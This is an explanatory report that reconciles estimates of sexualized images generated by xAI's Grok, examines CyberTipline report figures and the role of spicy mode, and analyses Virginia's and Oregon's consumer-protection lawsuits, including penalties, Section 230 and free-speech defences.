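*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days. The reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 41 percent of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualized images of women.

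The Times's figure is lower than the center's 65 percent, but the center also counted men and children. The Paris research group AI Forensics analyzed about 20,000 images that @Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. Its report, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), found that 53 percent contained people in minimal attire, 81 percent of whom appeared to be women. Multiplying the two percentages suggests that about 43 percent of the images showed women in minimal attire, very close to the Times's figure.

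The Times and AI Forensics used their own methods and reached results broadly similar to the center's. This agreement is reassuring because Musk sued the center in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January 2026, according to Conger and colleagues.

AI Forensics also found that 2 percent of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, four times the center's 0.5 percent. The two figures don't conflict, because AI Forensics counted 18-year-olds, who are adults, and didn't limit its 2 percent to sexualized images. For the same reasons, applying the 2 percent to all 4.6 million images, which gives about 92,000, would not estimate the number of sexualized images of children.

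Two smaller counts are hard to reconcile. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, citing Bloomberg, says that Grok produced up to 6,700 sexualized images an hour over a 24-hour period. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* attributes what seems to be the same analysis to the researcher Genevieve Oh, but gives 6,700 as the total for the 24 hours. The hourly figure is probably right, because it implies about 160,000 images a day, which is not far from the Times's average of 200,000.

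Indicator also reports that Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, estimated roughly one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute on 31 December. That is far below the center's 190, but Copyleaks called its estimate conservative and counted only images it observed and judged nonconsensual. The two figures therefore can't be used to calculate what share of the center's images were nonconsensual.

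Even the lowest of the large estimates is very large by the standards of earlier deepfake sites. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023, according to research cited by the Times. The comparison is more useful for scale than for severity, because the forum's count covers sexual deepfake videos rather than bikini pictures.

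### What do the CyberTipline reports count?

Oregon also cites reports to the CyberTipline, which NCMEC runs. Silverman gives the combined totals for xAI and X Corp. as 116,850 in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026. Many of these reports may have nothing to do with Grok. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* explains that US companies must report online enticement and child sex trafficking as well as CSAM, so X Corp.'s reports can include real photographs of abuse uploaded to X, or adults who approached children there. One report can also contain several files, and in 2025 companies sent 61.8 million files in about 21 million reports.

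A large part of January's 220,234 reports must have come from X Corp. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley dated 22 April 2026, Fernández (2026), a government affairs executive at xAI, wrote that xAI had submitted over 127,000 reports so far that year. Even if xAI had sent all of them in January, X Corp. would still have sent about 93,000 that month. X Corp.'s actual number is probably much higher, since xAI presumably kept reporting in February, March and April.

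xAI gave a lower total for 2026, 73,604 reports, when it sued a user over alleged misuse of Grok, KION (2026) reported. The two totals are compatible if the lawsuit used data from earlier in the year. Otherwise they must count different things.

Some of January's increase may also come from old reports that xAI resubmitted. According to Fernández, xAI had resubmitted more complete reports on 28,255 users by 10 January. If the monthly totals count these as new, they could explain a noticeable part of the increase of about 103,000.

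X made an average of about 57,000 reports a month in 2024, according to the news article *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*, and xAI averaged about 11,000 a month in 2025. Their combined total for December was well above the sum of those averages, even though Grok's output on X didn't take off until the last day of the month. So something besides the surge in images probably raised the number of reports.

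The same article suggests that Grok at its peak may have been generating more CSAM than X finds in a month. This comparison assumes that the peak rate lasted a month, which would turn about 23,000 images in eleven days into about 64,000 in thirty. It also counts every sexualized image of a child as CSAM and compares a number of images with a number of reports.

#### The 135,000 reports from xAI

Oregon's other figure, over 135,000 reports, covers xAI alone in 2025. It comes from data that NCMEC gave to Congress. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarizes that data. More than 90 percent of the reports were not initially actionable because they contained too little information about the user. This was a serious failure, since it made suspects harder for police to find. But the lack of user information is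 little help in judging whether the material was abusive or whether Grok had made it.

xAI later resubmitted all its past reports with more information, according to the committee. Accounts differ on how willing it was. The committee says that NCMEC met xAI's staff and then had to take the problem to X Corp. before xAI fixed it, while Fernández wrote that xAI had promptly arranged a meeting. NCMEC says that xAI's reporting improved significantly in early 2026.

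Even a report that involves AI doesn't necessarily mean that a model produced an abusive image. Across all companies, NCMEC received these reports, among others, in 2025:

- over 7,000 of users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM;
- over 30,000 of users trying to create it by uploading a file and typing a prompt;
- over 145,000 of users applying AI to a CSAM file without a text prompt;
- over 12,000 of CSAM in training data;
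- over 133,000 that involved AI in some way but didn't contain enough information to show how.

Many of xAI's reports could belong to the last group because they lacked so much information. Others may describe attempts that Grok refused, and those would be evidence that a safeguard worked.

Automatic detection can also be badly wrong. Amazon reviewed its 1.1 million reports from 2025 and found that 99.6 percent were false positives, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon had been scanning AI training data, so xAI's error rate could be very different. Still, we can't assume that the 135,000 reports represent that many abuse images.

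### How many of the images came from spicy mode?

None of these studies or reports separates the Spicy setting from ordinary photo editing. The Times counted images that Grok's account posted on X, mostly in answer to public requests. Spicy was an option for making videos in Grok Imagine, which went to the user's app. The Times's count would not include a Spicy video that someone then posted from a personal account. The center's sample also contained only images. Spicy mode's share of the 3 million is therefore probably close to zero.

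The timing supports this. Spicy mode had been available since August, but Grok's output on X rose fourteenfold only at the end of December, just after X users got the editing tools and as Musk shared his bikini picture. Spicy mode may have helped create demand for sexual images, but it can't easily explain such a sudden jump.

The *Class Action Complaint* in California treats spicy mode and the December editing feature as separate. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) likewise distinguishes the 2025 feature in the standalone app from the @grok account that undressed people in images on request. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* uses the term more loosely, calling the images that X restricted in January "spicy". Anyone who combines that usage, or Rayfield's, with the center's estimate could easily conclude that spicy mode made 3 million images, but no study has found that.

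AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) comes closest to a breakdown by comparing X with Grok's app and website. On X, the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from around half to below 10 percent by 13–14 January. The app and website could still produce material that was far more explicit, including full nudity and sexual acts. AI Forensics did not report how common this material was or how much of it people made with the Spicy setting.

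Spicy mode could have produced a very large number of videos. TechSpot (2026) reported that xAI announced on 2 February that Grok Imagine had generated 1.245 billion videos in the previous 30 days. Most may have been harmless, and the announcement gave no figure for Spicy. But if one in a hundred used the setting, it produced over 12 million videos in a month, four times the center's estimate for images on X. Some of those would show imaginary adults, as Musk said the setting was meant to do, so the total would not be a count of victims.

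Newer CyberTipline reports may help a little with images of children. xAI now includes the prompt for a generated image when there is one, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, so investigators can more easily tell what a user asked Grok to make. But the prompt may not show whether the user had chosen Spicy, which is a menu option. To find out, the companies would have to match each video with a record of the setting.

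## What would Virginia and Oregon have to prove about spicy mode?

Virginia and Oregon are suing over what the companies told consumers, and Oregon is also suing over the decision to offer Grok with the safeguards it had. The states could therefore win much of what they want without tracing any image to the Spicy setting. Spicy mode would serve mainly as evidence of what the companies knew and how far Grok fell short of their promises. As in most civil cases, a state has to show only that its version of the facts is more likely true than not.

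### The claims

Each state makes three main claims, according to Popular AI. The last column gives the fact about spicy mode that would probably best support each claim.

| State | Claim | Most helpful fact about spicy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | The companies misrepresented their safeguards | The protections they described did not stop the setting from undressing real people |
| Virginia | They misrepresented how well they enforced them | Users repeatedly made sexual videos of real people and kept their accounts |
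| Virginia | They intentionally concealed risks | Staff knew what the setting could do to real people, and managers decided not to warn anyone |
| Oregon | They gave misleading safety assurances | The setting produced what their policies said they prohibited |
| Oregon | They did not disclose known, significant defects | They knew of the fault when a customer received the product |
| Oregon | Offering Grok without adequate safeguards was unconscionable | They released the setting knowing that people would use it on real photographs |

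All of Virginia's claims depend on what the companies told consumers or kept from them. The Virginia Consumer Protection Act mostly lists forbidden practices, such as misrepresenting the quality of a service, and has no general ban on releasing a dangerous product. For its first two claims, Virginia must therefore point to statements specific enough to be false. "Zero tolerance" may not qualify, because courts often dismiss broad boasts as puffery, meaning sales talk that no reasonable customer would take literally. X's announcement of 14 January is more specific, but its main promise was about the @grok account, not the Spicy setting in the app.

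Musk said the same day that the adult setting was supposed to undress only imaginary people, which partly fills that gap. If Virginia's investigators later got topless images of real people from that setting, the state would have both a statement about spicy mode and evidence contradicting that statement. The companies could reply that "supposed to" describes an aim rather than a guarantee.

Concealment is harder to prove because Virginia's Supreme Court held in 2001 that failing to disclose something violates the Act only if the business knowingly and deliberately decided not to disclose it. The consumer groups' complaint of August 2025 could show that xAI had been warned about spicy mode, but not that anyone there chose to keep quiet. Virginia would probably need internal messages or a witness to prove that.

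Oregon's defect claim rests on a rule that sellers must disclose any material defect they know of when they deliver goods or services. The defect would have to be that spicy mode also undressed real people, since the setting was designed to produce nudity. The date of delivery also matters, because a customer who got Grok Imagine on its first day in August 2025 may have received it before anyone at xAI knew of the problem. By mid-January 2026 the company certainly knew, but it could argue that the problem was public knowledge by then.

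### Could Oregon win without a false statement?

If xAI had never made any promises about safety and had accurately warned users next to the Spicy button that it might produce nude videos of real people, Virginia would have almost no case and Oregon's first two claims would fail. Oregon's third claim could survive, because warning the user doesn't protect the person in the photograph.

This is the most ambitious of the six claims. Oregon's statute gives examples of unconscionable tactics that involve taking advantage of a customer, such as exploiting the customer's ignorance or knowingly allowing a deal that brings the customer no material benefit. The man who wanted a sexual video got what he asked for, so Oregon would do better to treat the woman as the exploited customer. That could work if she has an X account, but not if somebody copied her picture from a yearbook and she has never used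 X or Grok. The statute's list is open-ended, though, so a judge could accept a new kind of unconscionable tactic.

### Do the states have to show that anyone was fooled?

Virginia and Oregon probably would not have to prove that users relied on a false statement in the way that a private plaintiff would. People who sue for themselves under Virginia's Act generally have to show that they relied on the false statement and lost something as a result. The section that lets the attorney general collect penalties mentions neither reliance nor loss. In a 2023 case against the makers of 5-hour Energy, a caffeinated drink, Oregon's Supreme Court held that the state did not have to prove that a false claim mattered to customers' decisions to buy. These rules make it much less of a problem for the states if X users never read a safety policy before posting their photos.

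The companies may argue instead that Virginia's Act doesn't cover free accounts. X and Grok were free to most people. The Act applies to consumer transactions, which it defines to include the advertising, sale or licensing of services for personal use. Virginia could reasonably answer that a company can advertise or license a service without charging for it.

### What could the courts order?

Both states want injunctions, which are court orders to stop the alleged violations. Popular AI points out that an injunction could outlast the dispute over penalties, and that its wording would determine what the companies had to change and how freely their engineers could choose a fix.

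That wording would depend partly on which type of claim succeeds. If a court finds only deception, the companies might be able to comply by changing what they say, for example by warning X users that strangers can alter their photos. Oregon's claim about unconscionable conduct gives a court more reason to order changes to Grok itself, such as a filter that compares an uploaded photo with the finished video.

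Virginia also wants the companies to pay restitution. Under its Act, a court can return money that a business acquired by unlawful means to the people it came from, if they can be identified. The people who paid for Grok were subscribers, including some who subscribed to make sexual images. Restitution would not compensate a woman whose picture they altered if she had not paid for Grok herself.

Disgorgement would make the companies give up money they gained unlawfully, regardless of who paid it. *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X that can make sexualized* (Nanguneri, 2026) reports that Oregon wants the company to surrender any profits it has made from the tool. Popular AI describes the demand more narrowly, as the return of gains tied to violations. The difference could be large, since most of Grok's revenue may have nothing to do with sexual images. The companies could object that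 both statutes refer to restoring money to the people who lost it, which is different from giving a business's profits to the state.

### How large could the penalties be?

Virginia's statute allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each willful violation, and Oregon's allows up to $25,000. The money goes to the state, not to the people in the images. According to Rankin, Virginia plans to prove the number of violations at trial.

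In Oregon, a violation can be "willful" even if the business didn't know it was breaking the law, as long as it should have known. In Virginia, a violation is presumed willful if the attorney general shows that the business continued a practice after a certified letter told it that the practice was illegal, but the business can rebut that presumption. The January letter from the 35 attorneys general may not qualify, since it mostly asked xAI for information and assurances.

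With 10,000 willful violations in each state, the maximum penalty would be $25 million in Virginia and $250 million in Oregon. But nobody knows whether 10,000 is the right order of magnitude, because the statutes don't define what counts as one violation in a case like this. The violation counts below are invented.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Virginia's maximum | Oregon's maximum |
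|---|---|---|---|
| Each separate false statement | 10 | $25,000 | $250,000 |
| Each subscriber who signed up after seeing one | 10,000 | $25 million | $250 million |
| Each account holder who saw one | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion | $25 billion |

Oregon's cap is ten times Virginia's, but the total can vary by a factor of 100,000 depending on what the judge counts. If Virginia's judge counted account holders and Oregon's counted statements, Virginia could collect up to 10,000 times as much. Popular AI reports that Oregon has asked its court to count every misrepresentation, omission and unconscionable tactic separately. That request doesn't settle whether a policy that a million people could read counts once or once for each of them.

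A California case shows how much the count can affect the penalty. California also had a $2,500 cap when it sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge counted individual pieces of marketing and imposed $1,250 for each. In 2022 an appeals court removed about $42 million for sales conversations, because the state hadn't shown what the salespeople said, and approved the remaining $302 million or so. Virginia would face a similar problem if it could not show which consumers saw which assurance.

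Multiplying either cap by the estimated 3 million sexualized images on X would be a mistake, because most of those images presumably had no connection with Virginia or Oregon, and an image is not a statement to a consumer. Oregon might argue that each image was a separate result of an unconscionable practice, but it reportedly asks to count the tactics. Judges can also set penalties far below the maximum, and the US Constitution forbids excessive fines.

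### Can the companies blame their users?

The companies' statement blames people who worked around the safeguards, which is a poor answer to the misrepresentation claims. A user who makes an illegal image has done wrong, but the company may also have misled people about how hard it was to make one. Virginia could win on that claim whatever happens to the user.

The defense is more useful for contesting willfulness and the size of the penalties. If the companies' records show that Grok usually refused to undress real people, and that most users who succeeded had used elaborate workarounds, the safety assurances will look like honest descriptions of imperfect filters. The topless clip that The Verge's reporter got from the Spicy setting is a problem for this defense, and the states would want to know how often ordinary users got similar results.

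For its last claim, unconscionability, Oregon would need to show that the misuse was predictable and that fairly ordinary safeguards would have prevented much of it, because courts don't usually find it unconscionable just to sell a product that customers can misuse.

### Would free speech protect spicy mode?

The First Amendment does not protect false or misleading advertising, so it is unlikely to defeat the claims about safety assurances. It could matter much more for a court order restricting what Grok may generate. Sexual images of imaginary adults are generally lawful in the United States unless they are obscene, so an injunction against the whole Spicy setting would restrict a good deal of lawful expression. An injunction limited to images of real people would be easier to defend.

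xAI has already used the First Amendment against a Minnesota law that forbids companies from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original photo doesn't show them. It sued the state's attorney general on 27 July 2026, arguing that the law was too broad and restricted speech because of its content. The penalty is $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

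Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's nudification ban on 31 July and again on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch. He also found "without hesitation" that the balance of the two sides' interests heavily favored Minnesota, as quoted in Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. He noted that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images, according to Klasfeld (2026) in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*. The US Justice Department had supported xAI.

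On 2 October a federal appeals court put Minnesota's law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), a Reuters story. This is a good sign for xAI, because appeals courts normally consider whether the side asking for such an order is likely to win. But the court hasn't ruled that the law is unconstitutional, and its order doesn't bind the courts in Virginia or Oregon.

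The Minnesota case is more relevant to Oregon's third claim than to the other five. Minnesota restricts the tool itself, and that claim similarly challenges the decision to offer Grok without adequate safeguards. Under the other claims, the companies could still offer the same tool if they described it honestly.

xAI also told the appeals court that Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against nudified or sexualized images of real people, MPR News reports. A statement to a court isn't advertising, so it probably can't be a consumer-law violation in its own right. But Virginia could set it beside the inconsistent results that its own investigators got shortly before suing.

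### Does Section 230 apply to images that Grok made?

Section 230 is a federal law from 1996 that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. That is why people usually can't sue a social network over a user's defamatory post. The law does not protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information.

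The companies could argue that the user supplied both the photograph and the request, so Grok was only a tool, like photo-editing software. The states can reply that the user supplied a picture of a dressed woman and Grok generated the nude body. Their reply is especially strong for the Spicy preset, because xAI designed it. Ron Wyden, the Oregon senator who co-wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that it does not cover generative AI, though courts interpret the words of a law and needn't follow its author's later opinion.

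X has a better defense for some of what happened after Grok made the images. If a man made a video in Grok's app and posted it from his own account, X was hosting a user's post. Claims that X should have removed it sooner come close to what Section 230 forbids. The defense is weaker when the @grok account itself posted the image.

Section 230 often doesn't bar claims about a company's own promises. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled on a suit against Yolo, an anonymous messaging app that had promised to unmask and ban users who harassed others. The court let the claim about the broken promise proceed but held that Section 230 barred claims that the app was defectively designed. By that reasoning, Virginia's claims and Oregon's first claim are fairly safe. Oregon's claim about Grok's design is more likely to be barred, although Grok made the pictures itself, while Yolo only carried messages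 that its users had written.

The claims about specific safety assurances seem most likely to survive an early motion to dismiss, and Oregon's claim of unconscionable conduct seems least likely to. This is a prediction, not a report of any ruling.

### What other cases could show

The City of Baltimore's suit of March 2026 is the closest model for the two states. Like the states, the city is asking for civil penalties and an injunction. It has also demanded a jury trial. Insurance Journal reported that the city's lawyers described it as the largest city to sue xAI over deepfakes. The city argues that the local court has authority over xAI because the company operates in Baltimore, according to the local technology news site Technical.ly.

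Baltimore is relying on its own ordinance. Ben Yelin of the University of Maryland told Technical.ly that cities often do better when they allege violations of state consumer protection law than when they rely only on local law. Virginia and Oregon avoid that weakness by enforcing state statutes. If Baltimore wins, its theory of deception will look more promising elsewhere, but a loss due to the limits of a city ordinance would be little evidence of how the states will do.

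KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake* describes a procedural dispute in the federal class action in San José. Four people who say Grok made sexualized images of them want to remain anonymous and keep the case in California. The company wants to pause the case and move it to Texas. The judge had not yet decided when KQED reported on the dispute.

The class action complaint accused xAI of responding to the outrage by exploiting the women "for additional commercial profit" when it limited the tool to paying users, Tech Policy Press reported. Virginia makes a very similar accusation. But the class action plaintiffs have to connect Grok to their own injuries, while the states don't have to do that for every person in an image. A class action could therefore fail for lack of proof about particular pictures without damaging Virginia's case.

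Jones's office has also had some success with consumer protection claims against Meta. In a press release, *ICYMI*, the office said that a court had fully denied Meta's request for summary judgment, which allows Virginia and other states to take their case over harm to children to trial. The denial means that the judge found issues to try, but it doesn't decide whether the states are right. Still, a state that gets this far has usually obtained internal company documents, and such documents would be valuable to Virginia in a case about spicy mode.

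The companies did not have to answer Virginia or Oregon in court by early December. A defendant normally has 21 days after receiving the papers to respond in Virginia and 30 days in Oregon. The companies may also try to move the cases to federal court. They would need a basis other than Section 230, because a federal defense to a state-law claim normally isn't enough to move a case.
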